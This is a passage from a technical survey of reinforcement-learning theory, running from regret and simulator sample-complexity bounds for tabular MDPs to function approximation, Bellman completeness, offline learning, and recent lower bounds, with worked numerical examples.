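Azar and colleagues saved that factor by replacing $H$ in the bonus with the estimated standard deviation of the next state's value. The value can vary by as much as $H$ at a single step, but it can't do so at every step of an episode. The variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most $H^2$. Over $K$ episodes the variances therefore add up to $KH^2$ instead of $KH^3$, and the sum of the bonuses becomes $\sqrt{HSA \cdot KH^2} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}$. (Azar and colleagues worked with transitions that are the same at every step, where the same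 saving gives $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$.)

In posterior sampling, which uses no bonuses, the learner draws one possible environment from its current beliefs before each episode and follows the best policy for that environment. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* proves that this method achieves the same leading rate, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every prior, but only for regret averaged over environments drawn from that prior.

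### The logarithm in the bonus

UCBVI's optimism has to hold for every state, action, step and episode at once. The more episodes there are, the more chances there are for some estimate to be badly off, so the bonus needs an extra factor:

$$b \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance}}{n}\,\log\frac{K}{\delta}}.$$

The logarithm is the same size on every visit to a pair, so it factors out of the sum, and the regret exceeds $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ by some power of $\log K$. Zamir and colleagues argue that a better proof could not remove this excess, because the corresponding bonus has been shown to cause the same excess in bandit problems, which have only one state.

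Zamir and colleagues removed the factor in October 2026 with a new version of the algorithm, MORE-UCBVI. They adapted an idea that Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck had used for bandits in 2009, which is to put the visit count inside the logarithm. Writing $v$ for the estimated variance, the main part of the bonus is roughly

$$b \approx \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}\,\max\left\{1, \log\frac{B}{nv}\right\}}, \qquad B = \frac{HK}{SA}.$$

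The logarithm now shrinks with each visit and has no effect after about $B/v$ visits. But the smaller bonus no longer guarantees optimism, so some estimates will fall below the true value, and the learner may then neglect a good action.

The new proof bounds the resulting loss. An underestimate at one step of the plan carries over to the step before, multiplied by at most $1+1/(4H)$, so it less than doubles over $H$ steps. Underestimation adds at most about $H^2K/\sqrt{B}$ to the total loss, and overestimation adds at most about $HSA\sqrt{B} + H^2K/\sqrt{B}$. Raising $B$ makes the bonuses larger but the underestimates smaller. The two kinds of term balance at $B = HK/(SA)$, where each equals $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

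The full result has a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Reg}(K)] \le C\left(\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A(\log K)^2\right)$$

for some constant $C$. The bound therefore matches the lower bound only when $K$ is sufficiently large, which here means larger than about $H^3S^3A(\log K)^4$. Researchers call the time before the leading term takes over the burn-in.

### What a 1% loss costs

Take a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, where each step pays at most 1. An average loss of 1% of the maximum is 0.2 per episode. Ignoring constants, the rate gives $\sqrt{H^3SA/K} = 0.2$, so

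$$K = \frac{20^3 \times 100 \times 4}{0.2^2} = \frac{3.2 \times 10^6}{0.04} = 8 \times 10^7.$$

Eighty million episodes is a lot for a problem whose transition table would fit in a spreadsheet, and that figure is only the middle of a wide range.

| Basis for the calculation | Episodes for an average loss of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Lower bound with its proved constant | does not rule out 8,000 |
| The rate without constants | $8 \times 10^7$ |
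| UCBVI's upper bound with all its constants, $\delta = 0.05$ | about $6 \times 10^{14}$ |

The last figure is for the easier case, where transitions are the same at every step. It comes almost entirely from a burn-in term, $2500H^2S^2AL^2$, where $L$ is a logarithmic factor of about 50.

MORE-UCBVI does not narrow the range. At $8 \times 10^7$ episodes its leading term is $1.6 \times 10^7$, but the second term is about $10^{11}$, even with $C = 1$. Total regret can't exceed $HK = 1.6 \times 10^9$, so the theorem gives no information here. The leading term dominates only after about $7 \times 10^{16}$ episodes, so the new result settles how regret grows in the long run but not whether eighty million episodes are enough. An earlier algorithm, a modified version of MVP, matches the benchmark $\min\{HK, \sqrt{H^3SAK}\}$ up to logarithms and so avoids the burn-in. By Zamir and colleagues' count,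 however, its logarithms multiply the leading term by $(\log K)^{5/2}$, which is about 1,400 here and again pushes the bound above $HK$.

### Learning from a simulator

A learner with a simulator doesn't need to explore. In the plug-in method, it draws $n$ next states for every state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and solves the resulting model. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved in November 2026 that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best from every state if

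$$n \ge \frac{37^2 \ln(16SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

This holds for every $\varepsilon$ up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest value any policy can have. Earlier analyses covered only part of that range or had extra logarithms of the horizon or of $1/\varepsilon$.

Suppose $S=100$, $A=4$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, so that values run from 0 to 100, and let the permitted error be 10. Then $\ln(16SA/\delta) = \ln(128{,}000) \approx 11.76$ and

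$$n \ge \frac{1369 \times 11.76}{10^{-6} \times 100} \approx 1.6 \times 10^8.$$

For all 400 pairs, this comes to about $6 \times 10^{10}$ samples, and the resulting policy may still fall short of optimal by a tenth of the scale.

The hard part of the proof is that the estimated best values are computed from all the samples, including those used to bound the error at a pair $(s,a)$. If the values of the next states were fixed numbers, one could bound that error by bounding how far their sample average is from its mean. In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues removed the dependence on the samples taken at $s$ by replacing state $s$ with a fixed payoff $u$ and using the resulting values of the other states, $V^{(s,u)}$. The right payoff is unknown, so the proof had to cover a grid of candidates, and the size of the grid added a logarithm to the bound.

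Zurek and Chen needed only two candidates. For each $u$ they measured how badly it fails the Bellman equation at $s$:

$$\phi(u) = \frac{u - r(s,a)}{\gamma} - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{(s,u)}(s').$$

This residual always rises with $u$, because raising the payoff by 1 raises no other state's value by more than 1. At the payoff that reproduces the estimated values, the size of the residual is exactly the sampling error they wanted to bound. So it is enough to find one payoff on each side and bound the residual at those two points. (If the plan doesn't use action $a$ in state $s$, one can delete the pair from the model without changing the values, and the dependence disappears.)

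They also proved a lower bound of the same form, $SA\ln(SA/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ up to a constant, for learners that fix the number of samples per pair in advance. The constants in the two bounds differ greatly. For an error of 1 in the same example, the lower bound is about 40,000 samples in total and the upper bound is about $6.4 \times 10^{12}$, more than $10^8$ times as many.

A cruder argument can even give a better number. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error at each pair, and planning magnifies that error by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. To estimate the best action values to within $\varepsilon$, it is therefore enough to have

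$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2SA/\delta)}{2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},$$

which is about $4.8 \times 10^6$ samples per pair for an error of 10. Zurek and Chen's theorem covers the same estimates but needs over thirty times as many samples. Its better power of the horizon makes up for the constant of 1369 only when $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds about 3,300.

The rate is still open for adaptive learners, which can use the results so far to choose the next query. The best lower bound that Zurek and Chen list for them contains $\log(1/\delta)$ where the upper bound has $\log(SA/\delta)$. In the example, these terms are 3 and 9. A 2013 result would have settled the rate for estimating action values, but Zurek and Chen found gaps in its proof.

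### Diameter, bias span and traps

Some systems run without discounting or resets, and the natural goal is then the highest average reward per step. How hard this is depends on how long a mistake takes to undo, which theorists measure in two ways. The diameter is the time needed for the longest necessary journey between two states:

$$D = \max_{s \ne s'}\, \min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s\right].$$

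The bias span, $W$, is the most that the starting state can change the total reward under the best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most the diameter.

Suppose the robot goes back to cell 1 whenever it reaches the charger, and a technician needs 1,000 steps to get it out of the pit. The diameter is then about 1,000. The best policy is to walk, which earns a quarter of a reward per step. The bias span is about 250, which is how much reward the robot loses by starting in the pit.

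Zurek and Chen showed that about $SAW\log(SA/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ simulator samples are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward. Their result uses the discounted plug-in approach with a discount factor chosen to suit $W$, so the developer has to know a bound on $W$ beforehand. Solving the estimated model directly for average reward doesn't require that bound and takes about $SAD\log(SA/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Both rates match lower bounds for non-adaptive sampling, up to constants.

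If the technician never comes, no policy leads out of the pit and the diameter is infinite, so the second guarantee no longer applies. The first doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting point, and here it is zero from the pit and 1/4 from the ledge.

In live interaction, the burn-in can be extremely long even without a trap. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, report that the only earlier algorithm that was both practical to compute and optimal in its leading term needed $W^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps to reach the optimal rate. With 100 states, $S^{40}$ alone is $10^{80}$. They reduced the burn-in to $W^2S^3A$. They also proved that without knowing $W$, no algorithm can bring the lower-order part of its regret below about $W^2SA$, whereas with that knowledge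 the dependence on $W$ is only linear.

### Problems easier than the worst one

The lower bound uses a different environment for each run length. The hidden advantage in that environment is about $\sqrt{HSA/K}$, so it is ten times smaller when the run is a hundred times longer. A real environment stays the same however long the learner trains, and it may have no hidden advantage at all.

In the extreme case, the environment is deterministic, and one sample per pair reveals the transitions exactly. In the simulator example, 400 samples would then be enough for a perfect policy. For the same number of samples, the worst-case theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 127,000, although the error can never exceed 100.

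Variance-dependent bounds cover this case and those in between. The algorithm of Zamir, Zurek and Chen has regret of about $\sqrt{SA \cdot \text{Var}}$ plus lower-order terms, where Var is the total randomness of the transitions along the learner's path. In a deterministic environment Var is zero, so the regret hardly grows with the length of the run. The algorithm estimates the variances as it runs, so the user doesn't have to specify the case beforehand.

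*Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* combines the variance with the gaps $\Delta_h(s,a)$. The part of its upper bound due to inferior actions is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sum_{\Delta_h(s,a)>0} \frac{\min\{H^2, \text{Var}^{c}\}}{\Delta_h(s,a)}\,\log K,$$

and a lower bound of the same form shows that this part is necessary. Here $\text{Var}^{c}$ is the most randomness that any policy can meet in an episode that passes through a given state. Rarely visited states count too, because over a long run they can still contribute much of the regret.

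A bound that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$ can still be larger when $K$ is small. In the 20-step example, suppose each state has one best action at each step and the other three are worse by 0.1, which gives 6,000 inferior entries. The sum above drops below the worst-case rate only after about $10^{11}$ episodes if the variance $\text{Var}^{c}$ is as large as it can be, and after about 160,000 if it is 1. The complete upper bound also has a term of $SAH^4\max\{S,H\}\log K$, which is larger than everything else at both points.

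The dependence on the gap can be weaker than in the earlier bounds. Zhang, Xue and Zheng (2026), in *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a variant of Q-learning with a variance-based bonus, which stores action values without building a table of transitions. In deterministic environments, their bound grows like $1/\Delta_{\min}^{1/3}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest positive gap. Making the gap ten times smaller roughly doubles this bound, whereas it multiplies the earlier bounds by ten.

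A learner that chooses when to stop can benefit from small variances and large gaps without being given them in advance. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, designed such a learner to find the best policy. In each episode, it takes the policy that currently looks best and samples possible environments from its posterior distribution until it finds one where that policy is not optimal. It then explores where the data would best distinguish that environment from the current estimate. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the number of episodes approaches the lowest possible for the environment, provided there is a single best policy. The theorem doesn't bound how far the number of episodes is from that minimum at any fixed $\delta$.

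Even with no randomness and large gaps, a tabular learner that knows nothing about its environment has to try each of the $SA$ state-action pairs at least once to learn what they all do. That is easy with 400 pairs, but a robot that sees the ledge through a camera has more possible states than it could ever visit.

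## Why the bounds break down in large problems

The tabular bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, and Zurek and Chen's lower bound shows that a better analysis can't remove this factor. If the robot's camera has just 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, it can produce $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) images. A tabular learner treats each image as a separate state.

Large problems therefore need function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable weights or a neural network estimates values or chooses actions from features of the state. The learner can then apply what it learns from one image to similar images. Ideally, the bounds would depend on the size of the class of candidate functions instead of the number of states. Gene Li's essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, following a tutorial by Agarwal, Krishnamurthy and Langford (2020), *FOCS 2020 tutorial on the Theoretical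 Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describes three obstacles to this: generalisation to unseen states, exploration, and the amplification of errors over the horizon.

### Generalisation

Generalisation on its own is manageable, as supervised learning shows. There, the learner gets examples with correct answers and picks the best hypothesis from a class $\mathcal{F}$. For a single hypothesis, the 738 observations from the slip-rate calculation are again enough. To cover the whole class at once, one divides the failure probability $\delta$ equally among the hypotheses, which gives

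$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a class of $2^{50}$ hypotheses, this comes to 7,670 examples. The class is $10^{15}$ times larger, but the learner needs only about ten times as much data, because it can test every hypothesis on each labelled example.

In reinforcement learning, realizability is the assumption that a model class $\mathcal{M}$ contains the actual environment, a value class $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the optimal action values $Q^*$, or a policy class $\Pi$ contains an optimal policy $\pi^*$. A model determines its optimal action values, which determine an optimal policy, so model realizability is the strongest of these assumptions and policy realizability the weakest. Agnostic learning makes none of these assumptions and requires only a policy about as good as the best in $\Pi$.

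### Exploration and the combination lock

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only after the right sequence of 50 presses. Opening it earns a reward of 1, and the learner gets no other feedback. There are $2^{50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}$ sequences, so a learner that tries them at random needs about $10^{15}$ attempts on average. At a million attempts per second, that takes about 36 years.

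The class of policies here is the same size as the class of hypotheses above, but a failed attempt rules out only one sequence. Even realizability of the model doesn't help, because a learner that knows it faces one of $2^{50}$ locks of this type still has no better method than trying sequences.

If the lock clicked after each correct press and reset itself after a wrong one, every failure would reveal one more digit, and the learner would need at most 51 attempts. So the number of policies doesn't determine how hard exploration is. What matters more is how many different places the policies can lead to, and theorists measure this with ratios between distributions of states. Let $d_h^\pi(x)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $x$ at step $h$, and let $\mu_h(x)$ be the share of that state in some data set. The concentrability of the data is

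$$C_{\text{conc}}(\mu) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\,\max_{h,\,x}\, \frac{d_h^\pi(x)}{\mu_h(x)}.$$

A value of 10 means that no policy in the class visits any state more than ten times as often as that state appears in the data. If the data come from a robot that always walked and the class includes a policy that runs, the value is infinite, because running can lead to the pit and the pit never appears in the data.

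Coverability is the lowest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\, C_{\text{conc}}(\mu).$$

Coverability is a property of the environment and the policies, and the learner doesn't need to know the best $\mu$. In the silent lock, $2^{49}$ different histories can precede the last press, and for each one some policy reaches it with certainty. Any distribution must give at least one of these histories a probability of $2^{-49}$ or less, so the coverability is $2^{49}$. In the clicking lock it is 2, because at each step the learner is either on track or not. For the robot with the camera it is at most six, one for each of the five cells and one for the pit, provided the image depends only on where the robot is. Coverability can therefore be small even when the number of states is very large.

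### Error amplification

The remaining obstacle arises even with excellent data. A learner with function approximation typically works backwards from the last step. It fits that step's values to the observed rewards, uses the fitted values as targets for the step before, and so on. Errors in the fit for one step therefore carry over to the fits for earlier steps.

In one 50-step problem, two states, A and B, both lead to B. Rewards are noisy but average zero, so all true values are zero. The learner uses a separate weight $w$ for each step and predicts a value of $w$ in A and $2w$ in B. These predictions are exactly right when every weight is zero, so realizability holds. The data come equally from A and B, so the concentrability is only 2.

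If the weight at the next step is $w'$, the target is $2w'$ in both states. The least-squares fit to these targets is

$$w = \frac{1 \cdot 2w' + 2 \cdot 2w'}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.2\,w'.$$

An error of 0.01 in the last weight therefore becomes $0.01 \times 1.2^{49} \approx 76$ in the first. (John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published the original version of this example in 1996.)

The formula fails because it cannot represent its own targets, which are the same in A and B. Bellman completeness rules this out. Define the one-step update of a function $f$ as

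$$(\mathcal{T}f)(x,a) = r(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} f(x',a')\right],$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The class $\mathcal{Q}$ is Bellman complete if, for every $f$ in the class for step $h+1$, the update $\mathcal{T}f$ is in the class for step $h$. Adding a constant term to the formula is enough here. The fit then reproduces the targets exactly, and an error of 0.01 stays 0.01.

Brantley and Kakade give the general argument in *RL with Linear Features*. With completeness, the best fit equals the update, and an update never increases the largest error in a value function, so each step adds only its own estimation error. With realizability alone, the learner has to project the target back onto its class, and the projection can magnify the error at every step.

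### The double-sampling problem

A learner could avoid working backwards by searching its class for a function that satisfies the Bellman equation at all steps, meaning that $f - \mathcal{T}f$ is zero. But it can't observe $\mathcal{T}f$, which is an average over next states. After each action it sees only one next state and can compute one noisy target, $y = r + \max_{a'} f(x',a')$. The average squared difference from that target is

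$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f - y)^2\right] = (f - \mathcal{T}f)^2 + \text{Var}(y).$$

The variance depends on $f$, so minimising the left side favours functions that give all next states similar values. Suppose a coin toss sends the learner to either a good state, which always gives a reward of 1, or a bad state, which always gives 0. The table sums the average squared differences at the two steps.

| Candidate | Start | Good | Bad | Squared difference | After correction |
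|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Flattened values | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Without a correction, the learner chooses the wrong function. Drawing two independent next states from the same state and action, known as double sampling, would solve the problem, because the product of the two differences, one computed from each next state, has the right average. But in a large state space, a learner interacting live may never see the same state twice.

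Completeness lets the learner estimate the variance instead. For each candidate $f$, the learner finds the function in its class that best predicts the targets $y$, then subtracts that function's squared difference from the squared difference of $f$. Because the class contains $\mathcal{T}f$, the best squared difference is about $\text{Var}(y)$. The results are in the last column of the table, where the true values score best. If $\mathcal{T}f$ were missing from the class, the subtraction would also remove part of $f$'s real error.

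The GOLF algorithm keeps all functions whose corrected error is small and follows the one that predicts the most reward. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports that, under coverability and Bellman completeness, its regret over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{K C_{\text{cov}}}$, leaving out the horizon and logarithmic factors, and that the number of states doesn't appear in this expression.

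The learner can also get the second sample from a simulator. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner return to any state it has already visited and draw several next states from there. Their variant of GOLF then needs a polynomial number of episodes and assumes only realizability of $Q^*$ and coverability. They note that it is not computationally efficient.

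### Why completeness is an odd assumption

In the example with A and B, the class that contains only the zero function is Bellman complete, because updating zero gives zero. Adding the function with value 1 in A and 2 in B breaks completeness, because its update is 2 in both states and that function is not in the class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding even a single function can break completeness in general, although one wouldn't expect it to make learning much harder. Adding functions can't break realizability, because a class that contains the true function will still contain it.

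Engineers usually respond to a poor fit by enlarging the network. This makes realizability more plausible, but it also adds functions whose updates the network must be able to represent for completeness to hold. Zanette, in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, reports that completeness is generally thought too strong to hold in practice. Engineers also can't check it from the network's design, because it depends on the transitions and rewards the learner is trying to learn.

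### Linear values are not enough

If completeness is so implausible, realizability of a very simple kind might do instead. Suppose a known list of $d$ features describes every state and action, and the optimal values are a weighted sum of them:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i\, \varphi_i(s,a).$$

The learner has only the $d$ weights $\theta_i$ to find. In ordinary regression, a number of examples polynomial in $d$ would be enough.

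*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that planning can require exponentially many queries even when the optimal action-value function is linear in $d$ known features and a simulator accepts queries at any state. In problems with a fixed horizon $H$, any planner that reliably finds a good action needs at least $\min(e^{\Omega(d)}, \Omega(2^H))$ queries in the worst case, where $\Omega$ hides constants. In discounted problems the bound is $e^{\Omega(d)}$.

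Their construction uses the fact that a $d$-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. The actions in each state are a large set of such directions, and the hidden weights point along one of them. Trying any other action therefore reveals almost nothing about the right one. The best action has a large advantage at the start of an episode, but it shrinks at every step. Rewards come only at the last step, when the advantage is exponentially small and can't be distinguished from noise.

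In Weisz and colleagues' environments, only the rewards at the last step are random. This noise matters because without it, an algorithm from 2013 would choose suboptimal actions at most $d$ times, however many episodes it ran.

A stronger form of realizability also removes the difficulty. If the values of every policy, not just the best one, are linear in the features, a planner with a simulator needs only polynomially many queries. When $d$ features fit these values only up to an error $\varepsilon_0$, the planner can still get within about $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon_0$ of the best policy, ignoring factors that depend on the horizon. With 100 features, the loss is about ten times the error of the fit. A planner that must keep its loss proportional to $\varepsilon_0$, without the factor $\sqrt{d}$, again needs exponentially many queries.

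### Learning from a fixed log

When the learner has a log instead of a simulator, linear values for every policy are not enough to make learning efficient. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020, *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*) also assumed that the data vary well in every direction of the feature space. These assumptions make a one-step problem easy, because it is ordinary regression. For $H$ steps, they proved that the number of samples must grow exponentially with $H$, even to estimate the value of one given policy. The amplification from the A and B example causes this, and no algorithm can avoid it here.

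Realizability is not enough for efficient offline learning, even when the data cover the states well. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021) studied value classes that contain the true value function, with data of low concentrability. They found that learning from logs can be harder than learning online by an arbitrarily large factor, even with a constant number of features. They attribute this to what they call over-coverage. Concentrability requires the data to include enough of the states that policies visit, but the data can also include states that no policy would ever reach, and these can make different environments look alike.

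In practice, a log rarely covers what every policy would do. The most we can hope for is that it covers the best policy, which is known as partial coverage. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) showed in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that Bellman completeness is not enough in this case, even with only four candidate functions.

In their example, the learner first chooses between two actions that pay 1 with probabilities $1/2$ and $1/2+\Delta$. The better action leads to a large group of intermediate states, and from there to a place where the logged action is the best one. The worse action leads, through another large group, to a place where one of two actions pays 1 but the log contains neither. All intermediate states have the same optimal value, so the value functions can't tell the two groups apart. The learner can find out which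 first action is safe in two ways. It can compare the first rewards, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, or wait until the same intermediate state turns up in two separately recorded transitions, which takes about $\sqrt{S}$. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy therefore requires at least about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\left\{\sqrt{S},\, \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

samples. With $\Delta = 0.001$ and $10^{12}$ states, the minimum is a million. A supervised learner could choose among four hypotheses with a few hundred to a few thousand examples at ordinary accuracies.

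The format of the log can also make a difference. Wang, Foster and Kakade's samples are separate transitions, whereas *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) uses independent trajectories. It also assumes that the values of every policy are linear and that the log covers the feature space well. Under these assumptions, the number of samples needed is polynomial in the horizon and the number of features, without Bellman completeness.

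### Where learning is possible

The best-known positive results make completeness a consequence of how the environment works. In a linear MDP, not only the values but also the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\varphi_i(s,a), \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_i \omega_i(s')\,\varphi_i(s,a).$$

The update of any function is then linear in the features, because averaging over next states only changes the weights. So the class of linear functions is Bellman complete.

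Steier gives the sample complexity of a standard optimistic algorithm for linear MDPs as about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. (He calls the assumption "linear realizability", but Weisz and colleagues' lower bound would apply if only the values were linear.) With 10 features, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is $4 \times 10^9$ episodes, fifty times the tabular rate for 100 states and 4 actions. Ignoring constants, the linear bound is lower only when there are more than $d^3H = 20{,}000$ state-action pairs, but it does not grow with the number of states.

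The Bellman-Eluder dimension covers a wider range of problems. An optimistic learner follows the candidate function that predicts the most reward. If the resulting policy earns less than predicted, the function must violate the Bellman equation somewhere along the way, and the learner can discard it. The Bellman-Eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each one reveals an error that the data from the earlier ones could not. If this dimension is small, the learner can overestimate its reward only a limited number of times. In the silent lock it is about $2^{50}$, because the error in each candidate function shows up only when the learner tries that function's sequence of actions.

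The Bellman-Eluder dimension misses some learnable problems, though Steier describes it as the broadest sufficient condition for learning with rich function classes. For example, if clouds drift past a window, the robot's camera images depend partly on something its actions don't influence. Mhammedi and colleagues note that the Bellman-Eluder dimension can be arbitrarily large in problems of this type, while coverability is at most the number of underlying states times the number of actions.

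The decision-estimation coefficient is an attempt to find one quantity that is both sufficient and necessary. For a current estimate $\bar M$ of the environment, it is

$$\min_{p}\,\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\left[V_M(\pi_M) - V_M(\pi) - \gamma\, D\big(M(\pi), \bar M(\pi)\big)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the learner's random choice of policy, $\pi_M$ is the best policy in environment $M$, and $V_M(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ in $M$. $D$ measures how different the observations from running $\pi$ would look in $M$ and in $\bar M$, and $\gamma$ is a weight, not the discount factor. The coefficient is small if the learner can choose $p$ so that, in any environment where it would lose much reward, its observations would also differ noticeably from those in $\bar M$. In the silent lock, let $\bar M$ be a lock that never opens. Whatever $p$ is, it gives some sequence a probability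 of at most $2^{-50}$. If that sequence is the code, the learner loses almost the whole reward, and its observations almost never differ from those in $\bar M$. The coefficient therefore stays near 1 until $\gamma$ reaches about $2^{50}$.

*An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) describes a remaining gap of $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ between the upper and lower bounds on regret, which comes from estimating the model. The paper's version of the decision-estimation coefficient depends on the class of value functions instead of the class of models. In Bellman-complete problems with a small Bellman-Eluder dimension or small coverability, it lowers the regret of methods based on the coefficient from order $K^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{K}$, a rate that optimistic algorithms had already reached.

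### Can learning do without completeness?

Li's essay poses two problems about whether completeness is necessary. In both, the learner must find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with probability at least 0.99.

1. The learner has a value class $\mathcal{Q}$ that contains $Q^*$ and interacts with the environment online. Can it succeed with a number of samples polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$, $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$, $A$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$?
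2. The learner has a policy class $\Pi$ that contains $\pi^*$, and it can start episodes at any step from states drawn from an exploratory distribution $\mu$. Can it succeed with a number of samples polynomial in $C_{\text{conc}}$, $\log|\Pi|$, $A$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$?

The policy problem includes resets because a policy class gives too little guidance for exploration. In 2023, Jia and colleagues introduced the spanning capacity, a measure for agnostic learning from a policy class. It is the coverability of the class in the worst possible environment, and it is exponential in the horizon for many classes, including the class of all sequences of button presses. Li's essay reports that low coverability in the actual environment is not enough for policy-based learning, even with a simulator.

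Classical methods for learning with resets require policy completeness, which means that for every policy $\pi$ in the class and every step, the rule "take the action with the highest $Q^\pi$" is also in the class at that step. One such method, policy search by dynamic programming, learns the last step's rule first and works backwards. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves that no method can avoid this assumption for arbitrary policy classes. It also shows that policy search by dynamic programming can fail with a realizable class in a problem of only two steps, but this result does not rule out a better algorithm for realizable classes.

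In August 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) gave a negative answer to the policy problem, with results obtained through OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Pro. It proved that a learner can need a number of trajectories exponential in $H$ even with two actions and concentrability of at most 4 over all possible policies. The theorem covers deterministic algorithms that return a policy from the class.

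Li's construction is a combination lock with a second lock that stops resets from helping. At each step the environment is in one of four hidden states, and the learner receives an observation that almost never repeats, so the learner can't recognise the state. An episode run from the start gives a reward of $1/2$ if the whole first half of the action sequence is correct and 0 otherwise. A reset in the first half lands in each hidden state with probability $1/4$, and the final reward depends on the remaining actions.

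| Hidden state at reset | Mistake in the first half | Mistake only in the second half | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In both columns with a mistake, the learner gets a reward of $1/2$ half the time and 0 otherwise. Finishing the first half correctly improves the result from the good state and worsens it from the verifier state by the same amount, so the learner can't work out the code one press at a time from the middle. Only a completely correct sequence changes the rewards. After a reset in the second half, the reward is $1/2$ or 0 equally often, whatever the learner does. With 50 steps, the learner has to guess at least 25 presses at once from any useful starting point.

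A stricter coverage condition, pushforward concentrability, helps somewhat. It compares $\mu$ with the next-state distribution after every state and action, not just with the states that policies visit from the start. If it is bounded by a constant $C$, Li's algorithm needs about $(AC)^{2\sqrt{H}}$ trajectories, ignoring smaller factors. The algorithm divides the episode into $\sqrt{H}$ blocks and chooses actions at random within each block, so errors multiply only at the boundaries. A matching lower bound shows that the $\sqrt{H}$ in the exponent is unavoidable. For $H=50$, $A=2$ and $C=8$, the bound is about $10^{17}$, more than the number of sequences in the silent lock, so the improvement matters only for longer episodes.

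The value problem is still open, but two variants have positive answers. In the variant by Mhammedi and colleagues, the learner can reset to states it has already visited. In the other, the learner also has a class of functions that contains the ratios between different policies' state distributions. According to Li's essay, Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that the answer to the original problem is no.

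A proof of that conjecture would need an unusual family of environments. The family would need about $2^{2^H}$ members, because coverability and a realizable model class are enough for learning with a number of samples polynomial in $\log|\mathcal{M}|$. Together they could have only about $2^H$ optimal value functions, because the problem allows a number of samples polynomial in $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$. With far fewer, the learner could try each function's policy in turn. The lock in Li's policy result doesn't fit, because each way of assigning observations to hidden states has its own value function. The environments would also have to become easy to learn once the learner could return to states it had visited, and few known constructions do.

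## When data suffice but computation does not

The GOLF algorithm needs few episodes, but before each one it has to search all the value functions that still fit the data for the one that predicts the most reward. If the class has $2^{50}$ functions and the learner can only check them one by one, a single search takes as long as trying every code on the silent lock. A problem has a computational-statistical gap when a polynomial number of samples is enough to solve it but no polynomial-time algorithm can. Polynomial here means bounded by a fixed power of quantities such as the number of features $d$ and the horizon $H$.

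Linear regression has no such gap between data and computation. To fit 1,000 weights to 10,000 examples, a computer sets up and solves 1,000 linear equations, which takes about $10^{10}$ operations, or a few seconds. When optimal values are linear in $d$ features, a reinforcement learner also has only $d$ weights to find, but it sees a sample of a state's optimal value only if it follows the best policy from that state, which it doesn't yet know.

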